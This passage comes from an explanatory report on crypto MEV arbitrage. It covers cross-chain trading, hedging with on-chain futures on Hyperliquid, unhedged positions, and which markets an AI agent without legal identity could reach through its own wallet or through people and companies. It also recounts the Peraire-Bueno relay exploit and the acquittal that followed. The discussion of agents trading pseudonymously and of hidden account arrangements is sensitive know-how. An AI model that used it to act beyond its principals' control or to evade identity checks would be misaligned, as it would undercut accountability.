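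where R is the first pool's balance of the token used for payment and p is the ratio of the higher price to the lower. Take the earlier pool with 20 million USDC and 10,000 ETH, and suppose ETH sells for 2,010 USDC on the other chain. Then p is 1.005 and the profit is about $125. The searcher buys 24.9 ETH from the pool and, to sell at once, must already have that much on the other chain.

The model measures the cost of bridging by how much the token is expected to lose in value on the way:

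R(√p − 1)² − R(√p × e^(μd/2) − 1)²,

where μ is the token's expected annual return and d the bridging time in years. This cost is tiny for a typical bridge. If ETH were expected to fall by 10% a year, a wait of 242 seconds would cost about four cents in the example.

Random price moves are a much bigger risk. With annual volatility of 70%, ETH typically moves by about 0.19% in 242 seconds, which is $97 on this position. A rival may also close the price gap before the tokens arrive. A searcher with inventory can finish the trade while the gap is open, though it still bears price risk on the ETH it holds all day.

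Öz and colleagues found 242,535 completed arbitrages across nine blockchains from September 2023 to August 2024, totaling $868.6 million in volume. About 67% used tokens already held on the chains involved. These trades settled in a median of nine seconds, compared with 242 seconds for trades that used a bridge.

The five largest addresses made more than half of the trades. One of them, beginning 0xCA74, reached almost 40% of daily volume after an Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 made layer-2 transactions much cheaper. The market was open to anyone who had capital on several chains and a way to move it between them when it ran out on one of them. Some of the bridges used to move tokens between chains are run by companies, which could fail while holding a searcher's tokens.

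### How the profits compare

Mancino and Sevim put the profit from those cross-chain trades at $8.65 million, or about $36 per trade. The table compares this with figures for arbitrage between Ethereum pools and with Wu and colleagues' estimate for CEX-DEX arbitrage.

| Strategy | Period | Revenue | Fees and payments | Profit | Profit per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between pools on Ethereum | 2023 | $37.8 million | $28.9 million | $8.9 million | $0.7 million |
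| Between chains | September 2023 to August 2024 | – | – | $8.65 million | $0.7 million |
| CEX-DEX on Ethereum | August 2023 to March 2025 | $233.8 million | $144 million | $90 million | $4.7 million |

By these figures, CEX-DEX searchers earned more than six times as much per month as searchers in either of the other markets. The true gap could be smaller because the CEX-DEX estimate is an upper bound and the periods only partly overlap. It could also be larger because some of the $144 million went to builders with the same owners as the searchers. None of these totals includes 2026.

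Payments to builders don't show whether searchers earn more from atomic or non-atomic MEV. Zhang and colleagues attribute 23% of builders' trading revenue between September 2023 and August 2025 to non-atomic MEV, but the other 77% includes fees from ordinary swaps and Telegram bots as well as atomic MEV. Payments also don't measure searchers' profits, since a searcher that pays a builder more may be keeping less.

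Pahari and colleagues give a much higher estimate. They report that arbitrage and liquidation bots on Ethereum made 289,583 ETH in 23 months, which at $2,500 per ETH is about $31 million a month. They describe subtracting transaction fees but not direct transfers to builders, so some of this was probably not profit. But the figure is also about ten times the monthly revenue in Sarenche and Liu's data before any payments are subtracted. More trading in later years may explain part of the difference, but the total is too far from other evidence to rely on. The missing transfers are less of a problem in Pahari and colleagues' layer-2 figures, because bots there mostly pay for priority through the transaction fee.

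Ladóczki and colleagues offer a closer comparison, using one large ETH-USDT pool in September 2025. From observed trades, they list average daily amounts of $136 for atomic arbitrage and $414 for sandwiches. For CEX-DEX arbitrage, their model predicts $1,454. They don't separate what searchers kept from what searchers paid builders.

A pool like this one suits CEX-DEX arbitrage because both of its tokens trade heavily on centralized exchanges. Arbitrage between pools covers a much wider range of tokens. In Pahari and colleagues' data, it involved 24,288 pools on Ethereum. Many newer tokens aren't traded on any centralized exchange, so a verified exchange account gives a searcher no better price for them and no place to hedge.

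## Trading without an exchange account: on-chain hedges and unhedged positions

A CEX-DEX searcher can read Binance's prices without an exchange account, so it needs one only to offset its trades in the pool. If it could make the offsetting trade quickly and cheaply on a market open to any wallet, it would not have to verify its identity. The best candidates are futures exchanges that run on a blockchain. The searcher could also skip the offsetting trade and hold the tokens.

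### Selling futures instead of ETH

A perpetual future is a contract that tracks the price of an asset such as ETH and never expires. A trader who sells the contract, or "goes short", gains when the price falls and loses when it rises. The trader doesn't have to own any ETH but must deposit collateral, called margin, to cover possible losses.

In the worked example, ETH costs 2,000 USDC in the pool and $2,010 elsewhere. Suppose the searcher buys 20.17 ETH from the pool for 40,434 USDC and sells futures on the same amount at $2,010. If ETH then drops to $1,900, the tokens lose about $2,200 and the futures gain about the same amount. The searcher keeps the $100 difference whichever way the price moves. A futures fee of 0.045% takes $18, which leaves $82 before gas and the builder's payment.

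Hyperliquid is the largest exchange of this kind. Zhai's *Public Trader Identity* (2026) puts Hyperliquid's average volume in July 2026 at $6.6 billion a day, or 36.8% of trading on decentralized exchanges for perpetual futures. Hyperliquid keeps an ordinary order book, but its validators process every order as a transaction on its own blockchain.

### The break-even gap

Hyperliquid's *Fees* lists a futures taker fee of 0.045% for a new wallet. On Binance, a customer has to reach VIP 3 and pay fees in BNB to get that rate.

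The comparison is incomplete because a searcher that sells its ETH on Binance has closed its position, while one that shorts futures still owns the ETH and eventually has to buy back the futures. If the pool's price later rises far enough above the market, the searcher can sell the ETH to the pool and buy back the futures as part of a second profitable trade. Otherwise, it has to pay to close both positions. Selling the ETH in another pool with a 0.05% fee costs about $20. Buying back the futures costs $18 immediately, or $6 with an order that waits in the book and pays the 0.015% maker fee.

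The table uses the same pool and price as before. The last two rows include the cost of closing the position, and the searcher can choose a smaller trade to account for it.

| Hedge | Fee on the hedge | Smallest gap worth trading | Profit at $2,010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance VIP 9, fee paid in BNB | 0.01725% | 0.067% | $93 |
| Binance, ordinary | 0.10% | 0.150% | $61 |
| Hyperliquid, new wallet | 0.045% | 0.095% | $82 |
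| Hyperliquid, over $7 billion traded in 14 days | 0.024% | 0.074% | $90 |
| Hyperliquid, same volume and 500,000 HYPE (its token) staked | 0.0144% | 0.064% | $95 |
| Hyperliquid, new wallet, closed later with a waiting order | 0.045% + 0.015% | 0.160% | $57 |
| Hyperliquid, new wallet, closed later at once | 0.045% + 0.045% | 0.190% | $48 |

In the earlier bidding example, a top-tier Binance customer offered the builder $74. A searcher with $82 can beat that offer and keep a few dollars, but a searcher with $57 can't. The on-chain hedge is most competitive when prices swing back and forth, because the searcher's later trades then close earlier ones. In a long move in one direction, it does slightly worse than an ordinary Binance account.

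Former engineers at the trading firm Citadel built a rival exchange, Lighter, on a zero-fee model, according to CF Benchmarks. With no fee on the hedge, the smallest gap in this example would be 0.050% and the profit would be $101, but a wider spread between buying and selling prices could easily use up the difference.

### Collateral and forced closing

Under the rules in Hyperliquid's *Margining*, the margin for a new position is its value divided by the leverage the trader chooses. At five times leverage, the $40,534 short requires about $8,100 in margin. This is one advantage over the CEX version, in which the searcher must keep the full amount of ETH on the exchange.

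The exchange forcibly closes the position if the account's value falls below the maintenance margin, which is half the initial margin at the highest leverage allowed. Hyperliquid's *Margin tiers* gives the example of a contract with a limit of 20 times, where the maintenance margin is 2.5% of the position. At that margin, the short would stay open until ETH reached about $2,353, a rise of 17%. As on Binance, the ETH in the wallet doesn't count as collateral, so the searcher would have to sell some of it for USDC and send that to the exchange before the price rose that far.

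If the price falls, the futures account makes money and the wallet needs topping up. The searcher can withdraw the gains as long as the remaining balance covers the initial margin and is at least 10% of the position's value. Eco lists a flat fee of 1 USDC for a withdrawal to Arbitrum, and the searcher then has to move the money to Ethereum.

Hedging smaller tokens ties up more capital. *Dynamic Collateral Control for Permissionless Spot Perpetual Basis Trading* (2026) calculates how much margin a trader should set aside when hedging tokens with futures. The required share was larger on Hyperliquid than on Binance for every asset compared, with a modest difference for bitcoin and a much wider one for less-traded tokens.

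A sharp fall brings a different risk, auto-deleveraging. When the exchange can't close losing positions at a price that covers their debts, it may close other traders' profitable positions to make up the shortfall. On 10 October 2025, Hyperliquid liquidated $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes and left $304.5 million for profitable traders to absorb, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026). A searcher's short is profitable when the price falls, so the exchange could close it. The searcher would then hold 20.17 unhedged ETH, and every further $50 fall would cost about $1,000.

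### Funding payments

A perpetual future has no expiry date to pull its price back to the spot price, the price of the asset itself. Instead, traders on one side pay traders on the other. Hyperliquid's *Funding* gives the rate for eight hours as

F = P + clamp(0.01% − P, −0.05%, 0.05%),

where P is the average premium of the futures over the spot price, and "clamp" limits the second term to the range shown. Traders pay one eighth of F every hour. A positive F means that long positions pay short ones.

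As long as the premium is between −0.04% and 0.06%, the formula gives 0.01%, and the searcher's short earns about 50 cents an hour. But if the futures trade 0.20% below the spot price, F becomes −0.15% and the short pays about $7.60 an hour, which would use up the $82 in 11 hours. The cap is 4% an hour, or $1,600 on this position, so it offers little protection.

A rise in the premium also costs the searcher money directly. A searcher who sells the futures when they match the spot price and buys them back when they are 0.05% above it loses another $20.

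### How long the hedge takes

Glassnode placed 120 market orders on Hyperliquid from Tokyo in March 2026. The median time from sending an order to receiving confirmation was 884 milliseconds, of which only about 5 were network travel. Searchers elsewhere wait longer because all 24 of Hyperliquid's validators are in AWS's Tokyo region, and reaching them from Europe can take more than 200 milliseconds, as Poddar reported in *Hyperliquid traders in Tokyo gain 200ms edge over global rivals* (2026).

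Glassnode suggests that growth in traffic explains the difference between its result and the 0.2 seconds in Hyperliquid's documentation. The exchange's rules may explain part of it, because they make market orders like Glassnode's wait behind other types. According to Hyperliquid's *Optimizing latency*, the exchange almost always processes cancellations and new resting orders before orders that trade immediately, even across several blocks. It puts the time for a cancellation or a resting order at about 380 milliseconds.

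This priority protects market makers at the hedger's expense. If ETH drops while the searcher's order is on its way, market makers can cancel their old bids first, and the searcher sells at the new price. At an annual volatility of 70%, ETH typically moves about 0.012% in 884 milliseconds, or $5 on this position, which is tolerable for a trade worth $82 but not for one worth $5.

Hyperliquid also sells speed. Its *Priority fees* lists a charge of an extra 0.01% of the trade's value for each 45 milliseconds or so saved, up to 0.08%. The searcher would pay $4 for each step, or $32 for the full 360 milliseconds. A random price move causes no loss on average, so most hedges wouldn't justify the fee. Paying makes more sense when many searchers have bought from the same pool and are about to sell the same futures.

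### Prices still form on Binance

Arrakis' *An honest assessment of where crypto price discovery happens* (2026) found that prices typically moved on Binance about 700 milliseconds before they moved on Hyperliquid. It tested some traders' claim that Hyperliquid has replaced Binance as the place where crypto prices form. Binance led in all 29 assets studied over 16 days in February. The paper measured the lag by shifting one exchange's trade record in time until its price moves best matched the other's. Lighter, which matches orders on a central system and later proves the results on Ethereum, was only about 100 milliseconds behind Binance.

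Arrakis thinks a new price needs two rounds of agreement among Hyperliquid's validators, one for market makers to update their quotes and another for someone to trade at them. If so, the test overstates how long quotes are out of date, because it uses only completed trades. The direction of the result still fits Hyperliquid's design. Its funding formula uses the spot price from centralized exchanges, and according to its documentation, priority fees help market makers respond to price moves "driven by other venues".

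There is an exception when the main market is closed. Blockworks Research's *Unlocked by Hyperliquid Policy Center* finds that weekend prices on Hyperliquid usually predicted whether traditional markets would reopen higher or lower. This doesn't help a searcher trading ETH, because crypto trades on Binance all weekend.

The lag matters less for hedging than for signals, because a searcher can take its signal from Binance's public data and send only the hedge to Hyperliquid. If the price jumped five seconds before the Ethereum block, Hyperliquid would have caught up long before the searcher learned that its trade had succeeded. The lag rules out Hyperliquid as the source of the signal, because a searcher that relied on its prices would bid against rivals who had seen 700 milliseconds of more recent trading.

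Other on-chain traders also appear to watch Binance. *Herding or Racing?* (Bai, 2026) studied a Uniswap ETH-USDC pool for one week in 2023 and one in 2024. When different wallets made consecutive swaps above $100,000, they often traded in the same direction. A statistical model that used only Binance data accounted for nearly all of this agreement. On an on-chain order book for bitcoin futures, the same kind of model accounted for 73% to 84% of the agreement.

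### Who may use it

Hyperliquid does not ask traders for identity documents. Its terms exclude US residents, citizens and companies, and it enforces this by blocking locations, according to Datawallet's *Is Hyperliquid Available in the USA?*. Datawallet's *Hyperliquid Supported and Restricted Countries* also lists Ontario, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba as restricted. Anyone in one of these groups who gets past the block is still breaking the terms.

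Hyperliquid's official website may also screen wallets. In June 2026, a user reported on Binance's website that the Hyperliquid site had refused two of their wallets because an outside screening tool rated them "high risk". This is one person's report on a competitor's platform, and the refusal message concerned the website, not the blockchain. Still, Glassnode notes that all orders pass through a single public interface, so whoever operates it could in principle apply similar checks to bots.

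US rules may lead to identity checks for on-chain traders. In November, Michael Selig, chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said on-chain platforms could serve US retail traders by registering as an exchange or working with a registered one, as Khatri reported in *CFTC Chair Selig outlines how Hyperliquid and other onchain venues could enter* (2026). Either route would presumably put a regulated firm that must identify its customers between the US trader and the order book.

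### Do searchers hedge there?

The studies of CEX-DEX arbitrage can't show whether traders hedge on a centralized exchange, on-chain or not at all. Wu and colleagues assume that every hedge goes to a centralized exchange. *Quantifying Observable High-Frequency Swapping on Arbitrum* (2026) compared fast traders' swaps with Binance prices and concluded that arbitrage between venues was "plausible, but not verifiable".

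Hedges on Hyperliquid would be easier to detect, because it publishes each order with the wallet that sent it. A researcher could look for short positions opened within a second or two after pool purchases of matching size. Such matches would be strong evidence of hedging if they recurred thousands of times between the same two addresses.

Rivals could run the same search. Zhai ranked wallets on Hyperliquid by how prices moved after their trades and found a correlation of 0.52 between the rankings in one ten-day period and the next. Tracking the top wallets also improved forecasts of the price one second ahead. A searcher that always hedges from one address could reveal its pools and trade sizes to competitors, even if nobody knows its name. On Binance, only the exchange can see which customer placed an order.

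### Holding the tokens

The searcher may choose not to hedge. Suppose it buys the 20.17 ETH and the market price falls from $2,010 back to $2,000. If it sells all the ETH back to the pool before anyone else trades, it pays the pool's fee twice and loses about $40, whereas a hedge would have locked in an $82 profit.

Unhedged arbitrage could still be profitable on average. Bai valued pool trades 60 seconds after they happened and sorted them by how closely their direction matched the signal from Binance. In the third of trading volume that matched best, traders gained 0.042% in the 2024 sample and 0.051% in 2023, after the pool's fee. On the example purchase, that is $17 to $21. ETH typically moves about 0.10% in a minute, or $39 here, so the result of a single trade is mostly luck. Over 100 independent trades, the expected gain would be around $1,900, and the typical deviation from it only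 $390.

The harder problem is selling the ETH. Selling it in another pool with a 0.05% fee would cost $20, about the whole expected gain, before the searcher pays for gas and its place in the block. Bai's average includes traders who weren't arbitrageurs, so a skilled searcher might do better. But it would still need a much larger margin, or an opposite trade soon afterwards. If it waits an hour for that trade, the value of its ETH typically moves by 0.75%, or $300.

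This risk matters less to someone who wants to own ETH anyway. They can hold a mix of ETH and USDC and use it for arbitrage, as long as the mix never gets too far from what they would otherwise hold.

### Four searchers with no visible hedge

The four searchers that Wu and colleagues left out of their profit estimates, labelled Bard, Jinx, Tristana and Lux, may have worked this way. Together they made 2.7% of the detected transactions, or roughly 235,000. They traded only smaller tokens, where a prompt sale should push the price down noticeably. Yet their return per dollar stayed flat or fell slightly over the full ten seconds, while it fell sharply for other searchers in such tokens.

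Wu and colleagues had no sale price from which to estimate a profit, because no peak in returns marked the time of the hedge. Looking beyond ten seconds would have mixed in price moves unrelated to the trade. This noise averages out over enough trades, but the average still wouldn't show when the searchers sold, or whether they sold at all.

Wu and colleagues think the four most likely held their tokens, at least for those ten seconds. They might have hedged later, in small pieces, or on an exchange whose trades had little effect on Binance's price. Nothing in the data shows that the four lacked exchange accounts. Their trades show that a searcher can win many trades without an obvious immediate hedge, but not that doing so is profitable.

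### Trade sizes and tokens

The spread on Hyperliquid's ETH market averaged only 0.0062% in Zhai's data, so crossing it adds little to the cost of a hedge. A $40,000 hedge is more than four times the size of the average order that traded immediately, which was about $9,000, but it is probably small enough for a market that traded nearly $700 million a day. The largest searchers would have more trouble. The 19 in Wu and colleagues' sample traded about $420 million a day across all tokens. Moving all of that to Hyperliquid would increase its ETH volume by more than half, with much of the increase coming in bursts when prices jump.

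On-chain futures can therefore work for a searcher who trades ETH or bitcoin in amounts up to some tens of thousands of dollars and waits for price gaps well above 0.1%. A new wallet still cannot profit from the market leaders' typical trades, which earn less than 0.1%.

Smaller tokens offer wider gaps, and many of them have futures. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) covers 199 crypto futures markets on Hyperliquid, and Wu and colleagues looked for arbitrage in 287 tokens listed on Binance. The small markets are thin. In PUMP futures, the spread averaged 0.071% and the average order was about $1,000. Suppose a searcher earns $30, or 0.6%, on $5,000 of such a token. Opening and closing the futures position costs $4.50 in fees and about $3.60 in spread. If the searcher then has to sell the tokens in a pool that charges 0.3%, it pays another $15 and has about $7 left for gas and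 the builder. If it can sell them in an opposite arbitrage instead, it keeps most of the $30 to bid with.

If a token has no futures market, the searcher has to hold it or sell it quickly. At an annual volatility of 150%, the value of a $2,000 position typically moves by $9 in five minutes and $157 in a day, while the same 0.6% gain is worth $12. Unhedged trading is therefore limited to small trades with unusually wide price gaps that the searcher can exit quickly, unless the searcher is content to own the token.

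## What an AI agent can reach with no legal identity, and through people who have one

A Uniswap pool or a Hyperliquid order book works the same way for any wallet, whether a person, a company or an AI agent controls it. But an account at a centralized exchange requires a named customer, so an AI agent can get one only through a person or company. A private deal with a builder requires a counterparty the builder will trust, so an agent will usually need a person or company's help with that too.

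### Legal status in late 2026

As of December 2026, no known jurisdiction lets an AI system hold an exchange account or become a party to a contract in its own right. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that the law doesn't need to make AI systems legal persons, because it can already attribute their conduct to identifiable people and companies.

In 2000, the US Congress passed an electronic signature act that covers contracts made by "electronic agents". According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), a program can make a valid contract if its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An AI agent can therefore accept a builder's terms on behalf of a trading firm, but the contract binds nobody if the agent's action can't be attributed to a person or company.

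Most agents have a person or company behind them that wrote the instructions, first funded the wallet and pays for the server. A court may hold that person or company responsible for what the agent does. A recent California law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or who else was at fault.

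Delaware has come closest to changing the agent's own legal status. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which an AI agent would run day to day and which would have a single human or corporate member. Within a supervised trial, the company could own property, take on obligations and be sued in its own name. Delaware's secretary of state wrote the proposal with John Nay, a co-author of *The Phantom Agent*. Stan points out that the secretary would run the scheme and that Nay founded the firm building it.

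On 26 October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The state was still considering the law on 19 November, as Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

Even if Delaware passes the law, an AIC might not be able to open an exchange account. The company would be the legal person, but an exchange would still ask who owns it and who trades for it, and Binance would also require the main trader to pass the liveness check. The human member might pass it, but the AIC would then look to the exchange much like any other small company with a trading bot.

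Other firms might hesitate to deal with an AIC too. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents a paper by Claudio Zucca about who pays when an AI entity causes harm. Such entities would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could spread its business across many of them and leave little money in each. Many might also run on the same model, so one defect could cause losses in all of them at once. A lender would probably ask such a company for collateral or a guarantee from its owner, and legal recognition would be of little use to an agent that had neither.

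In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose any legal personhood for AI and recommend that natural persons stay in control. Their position differs from Delaware's plan, but less so on exchange accounts, because both leave a human or a conventional company for the exchange to identify.

### Strategies and arrangements compared

An agent could trade from its own wallet, use someone else's exchange account, or work through a company or group of partners that supplies accounts and signs agreements. The last three columns of the table show which strategies each arrangement allows. "Can help" means that a searcher doesn't need a deal but may earn more with one.

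| Strategy | Verified account | Negotiated deal | Paid access | Capital | Speed | Own wallet | Someone's account | Company or partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage between pools on Ethereum | No | Can help | Bids to builders | Low | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liquidations | No | Can help | Bids or priority fees | Low | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arbitrage on layer-2 chains | No | No | Network and priority fees | Low | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
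| Back-running private trades | No | For some feeds | Bids in auctions | Low | High | Open feeds | Open feeds | Yes |
| Arbitrage between chains | No | No | Network and bridge fees | High | Medium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correcting stale pool prices, with an on-chain hedge | No | Can help | Bids and futures fees | Medium | High | Wide gaps | Wide gaps | Wide gaps |
| CEX-DEX arbitrage with an exchange hedge | Yes | Can help | Bids and exchange fees | High | High | No | Yes | Yes |
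| Running a large builder | No | Yes | Bids to proposers | High | High | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |

An exchange account gives access to only one more strategy than a wallet does, but searchers using that strategy earned several times as much per month as searchers in either of the two open markets with comparable figures. A company can also get curated order-flow feeds, builder deals and credit.

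### An agent with only its own wallet

An AI agent with no legal identity faces almost no formal barriers on Ethereum. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralized finance, notes that anyone can even become a validator by staking ether, without agreeing to any terms of use. The stake of 32 ETH would cost about $64,000 at the $2,000 price in the earlier examples. The network chooses proposers at random, so a single validator rarely gets to publish a block.

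The business has low barriers to entry, but it isn't lucrative on average. At $3,000 per ETH, the 688 liquidation bots on Base earned an average of about $250 a month each, before the cost of a server or an AI model. A good bot would earn more, but many would earn less.

An AI model also responds too slowly to make each trading decision itself. Arbitrum's sequencer now collects transactions for 125 milliseconds before ordering them, while a large model may need seconds to work through a problem. The agent would more likely write a fast conventional bot, watch its results and revise the code. The cost of running the model would then not depend on the number of trades, so the agent could think for an hour about a change that improves thousands of later bids.

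Nobody can close the agent's wallet, but several parties can interfere with its trading. Builders can refuse its bundles, whoever pays for the server can shut the server down, and anyone with a copy of the private key can move the agent's tokens. Some companies, including Coinbase, host wallets for AI agents and let the developer set limits, such as a maximum transfer size or a list of approved addresses. An agent that uses a hosted wallet of this kind depends on both the developer and the host.

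### Demonstrations and live profits

The evidence that AI agents can find MEV is stronger than the evidence that they can keep earning it. In EVAGE, for example, AI agents wrote their own MEV bots, but the tests used historical blocks, where rivals cannot respond with higher bids.

Live trading adds that competition. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade crypto futures on Hyperliquid in a contest called Alpha Arena. After about two weeks, two of the models had made money and the other four had lost at least 30%. The contest showed that a model can operate an on-chain account with real money. The results are weak evidence of how skilled models are, because two weeks of leveraged trading depend heavily on luck and the models are now more than a year old. They were also betting on price direction, which is a different task from MEV.

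A convincing record of profit would have to cover months of live trading and subtract the costs of failed transactions, payments to builders, servers and model use. These costs can turn an apparent profit into a loss. In Pahari and colleagues' study, the fees for failed attempts alone did so for most of the seemingly profitable bots on Base.

Some successful searchers may already rely heavily on AI. A blockchain address doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the code behind it, and a firm with a profitable system has good reason to keep it secret. The lack of a public record of this is therefore weak evidence that AI agents cannot do this work.

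### Operating someone else's exchange account

An exchange customer who creates an API key for a program chooses what the program may do with it. On Binance, for example, trading and withdrawing are separate permissions. If a trading firm replaces its bot with an AI agent, the firm remains the customer and is responsible for the agent's orders.

A cautious account holder would let the agent trade but not withdraw. This restriction is awkward for CEX-DEX arbitrage, which moves tokens from one venue to the other. In the worked example, the exchange account ran short of ETH after two trades, and an agent without withdrawal rights would then need a human to move funds. The holder could instead allow withdrawals only to an agreed wallet, which protects against theft by the agent if the holder also controls that wallet.

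The agent's side of the arrangement is harder to protect. Suppose the agent supplied the 50 ETH on the exchange, worth $100,500 at a price of $2,010. The searcher in the earlier example kept $19 per trade after paying the builder. If the account holder gets half of that and the agent makes 20 such trades a day, the holder earns $190 a day. At that rate, the holder would need about 17 months to earn as much as they could take by emptying the account today.

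A smaller balance reduces this temptation but also limits what the agent can trade. The $93 trade alone needed 21.55 ETH on the exchange. Unlike a human investor in its position, the agent cannot sue the account holder in its own name. This problem does not arise if the account holder also owns the money, as an ordinary trading firm does.

If the agent breaks the exchange's rules or causes a loss to others, the exchange and the courts will look first to the account holder. A holder who hides that someone else supplies the money and takes the profits may also be giving false answers to the exchange's identity checks.

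A customer's permission may not be enough to give an agent the right to use a platform. Baker McKenzie describes a lawsuit in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that used customers' accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing. The district court temporarily barred the agent and, at that stage, rejected the argument that an AI agent automatically inherits its user's right to use a platform. The order is on hold during an appeal, so the question remains open. An agent that trades with an API key has a stronger case for access, because the exchange issued the key for use by software. The exchange can still change its terms or cancel the key.

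Identifying agents could make some of these disputes easier to resolve. A platform may need to know which person or company is responsible for an agent and to tell that agent apart from thousands of others running on the same model. A wallet address can help tell agents apart, as long as each keeps using the same one, but it doesn't name anyone responsible. In the US, Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Such a framework may not cover a searcher's bot.

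### Working through a company or partners

A company could give an agent nearly everything a leading searcher has. The company could open accounts at several exchanges, borrow from a prime broker, join an approved list for private order flow, and sign an agreement with a builder. People would answer the exchanges' questions and attend meetings, while the agent developed the strategies.

The company's directors could also cut off the agent's access, and any exchange, lender or builder could end its relationship with the company. The profits would belong to the company, and the agent would have no more legal claim to them than a trading program does now, even if it had found every trade.

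The agent's practical influence would depend on how hard it was to replace. Partners who could copy a finished bot might carry on without the agent. But searchers' advantages don't seem to last long. Only 11 of the 23 searchers that Wu and colleagues labelled were still active by early 2025. Partners might therefore keep the agent because the bot needs regular improvements to stay profitable.

People can help an AI agent without owning the company. A firm can employ engineers and compliance staff who take daily instructions from the agent. An agent with only a wallet could also pay people for individual tasks, but they could not sue it for unpaid wages, so they would probably want payment in advance or in small instalments. Someone who opened an account for the agent would also take on its legal duties, because the account would be in their own name.

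### Which deals need a legal identity?

A searcher's simplest deal with a builder requires very little trust. The payment is part of the bundle, so the builder collects it only if the block includes the trade, and neither side owes the other anything afterwards. An agent can make this deal thousands of times without a contract.

Rebates require more trust because the builder pays later. Kayle may have given up about $6 million for its relationship with Titan, unless Titan returned some of the money. If Titan had returned all of it in weekly instalments over the 19 months of data, each would have been about $73,000. If a payment didn't arrive, the supplier could stop sending transactions and lose only about that amount. Frequent payments can therefore provide some of the protection of a contract, even for an anonymous supplier.

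They work less well for confidentiality. A builder that leaks a trading strategy may do lasting damage before the searcher notices, and the searcher may never learn who leaked it. Credit is also a problem, because a lender that advances $1 million to an anonymous wallet has no one to pursue if the money disappears. The lender will demand on-chain collateral or refuse the loan.

Some firms in this market seem willing to judge partners by their performance. Yang and colleagues collected the requirements for builders from private channels in 2024, and company papers were not among them. An AI agent with enough money could meet MEV Blocker's market-share target under a pseudonym. Merkle accepted a conversation in place of a track record, and that route would depend more on its team's opinion of the agent.

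The searcher whose contract address begins 0xbdb3ba has become a new rival to Wintermute without being publicly identified. But its main builders may know the team, so its success doesn't show that large partners deal with complete strangers.

A pseudonym with a long record can be valuable, and its owner would lose that value by cheating. Partners are wary of newcomers because they have no such value to lose, and have more reason to be wary of an agent that can create a thousand new wallets in a minute.

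### Freezing tokens and tracing funds

An investigator or token issuer can act against a wallet before anyone knows who controls it. Circle, which issues USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving the token, and Tether can stop an address from sending USDT. In the worked example, the wallet held 56,783 USDC and 21.55 ETH after the first trade. If Circle blocked the address, the searcher would lose the use of more than half the wallet's value but could still move the ETH, which has no issuer. Issuers generally freeze tokens over suspected crime or sanctions, so an ordinary arbitrage bot's wallet is unlikely to be blocked.

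The public ledger also preserves a wallet's history. Somebody had to send an agent its first tokens, and that payment may lead back to an exchange with a customer's name on file. Later payments for goods and services can leave similar links. An agent's server and AI model cost money, and any human partner will eventually want to spend the profits.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

The first US criminal prosecution over an MEV exploit, against the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, tested both the protection a pseudonym offers and the law the charges relied on. In April 2023, the brothers took about $25 million from sandwich bots in about 12 seconds. They ran Ethereum validators and placed eight bait transactions that looked like purchases a bot could profitably sandwich. The bots bought the same thinly traded tokens first, expecting to sell them to the brothers at a higher price.

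The bots had sent these trades in private bundles. A relay was supposed to hide the block's contents until the validator committed to the block. The brothers' validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero (Chowdhary, 2026, *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*). The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents. The brothers then kept the bots' purchases in the block but replaced their own bait purchases with sales. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million in USDC for tokens worth $8.25.

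The indictment charged the brothers with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, wire fraud, and conspiracy to commit money laundering (*Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss*, 2024). Each count carried up to 20 years in prison. Police arrested the brothers in May 2024, 13 months after the trades.

Prosecutors alleged that the brothers used shell companies and multiple addresses to conceal their identities. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, the head of the tax agency's investigation said his unit "simply followed the money". According to Protos' *US indicts Ethereum validators for exploiting MEV trader*, one address that received some of the money was later frozen. Much of the rest, about $22 million, allegedly moved through an exchange account of the brothers' own company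 into a business bank account.

It isn't clear from the announcement which record first connected the trades to the brothers. Maria Vullo, a former New York financial regulator, guessed in *Crypto Experts React to Recent SDNY Ethereum Fraud Indictment* (Vullo, Payne and colleagues) that regulated banks and the need for dollars had exposed them. Her guess fits the trail of accounts, but she made it while arguing for tighter regulation.

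Two law-firm partners writing in the same collection, Usman Sheikh and former prosecutor Elizabeth Roper, thought the brothers' internet searches might matter more at trial than the technical evidence. The brothers had allegedly looked up wire fraud, its statute of limitations and extradition.

The case depended on the code instead. In their 2024 motion, the brothers argued that they had made no false statement to the bots, which traded automatically and never dealt with them. A jury could not reach a verdict in November 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on all counts, and there will be no retrial.

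Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, which is a falsehood that could affect what its recipient does. Chowdhary reports that Clarke found the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of" their recipient, the relay, because it never looked at them. The money laundering count depended on the alleged fraud, so it failed too. Clarke also described Ethereum as an adversarial environment "with no terms of use".

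The acquittal doesn't make such exploits legal. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke as saying that the question was not whether the conduct was moral, or "even whether it violated uncharged crimes". A different exploit might deceive software that does check what it receives, and other courts don't have to follow Clarke's reasoning.

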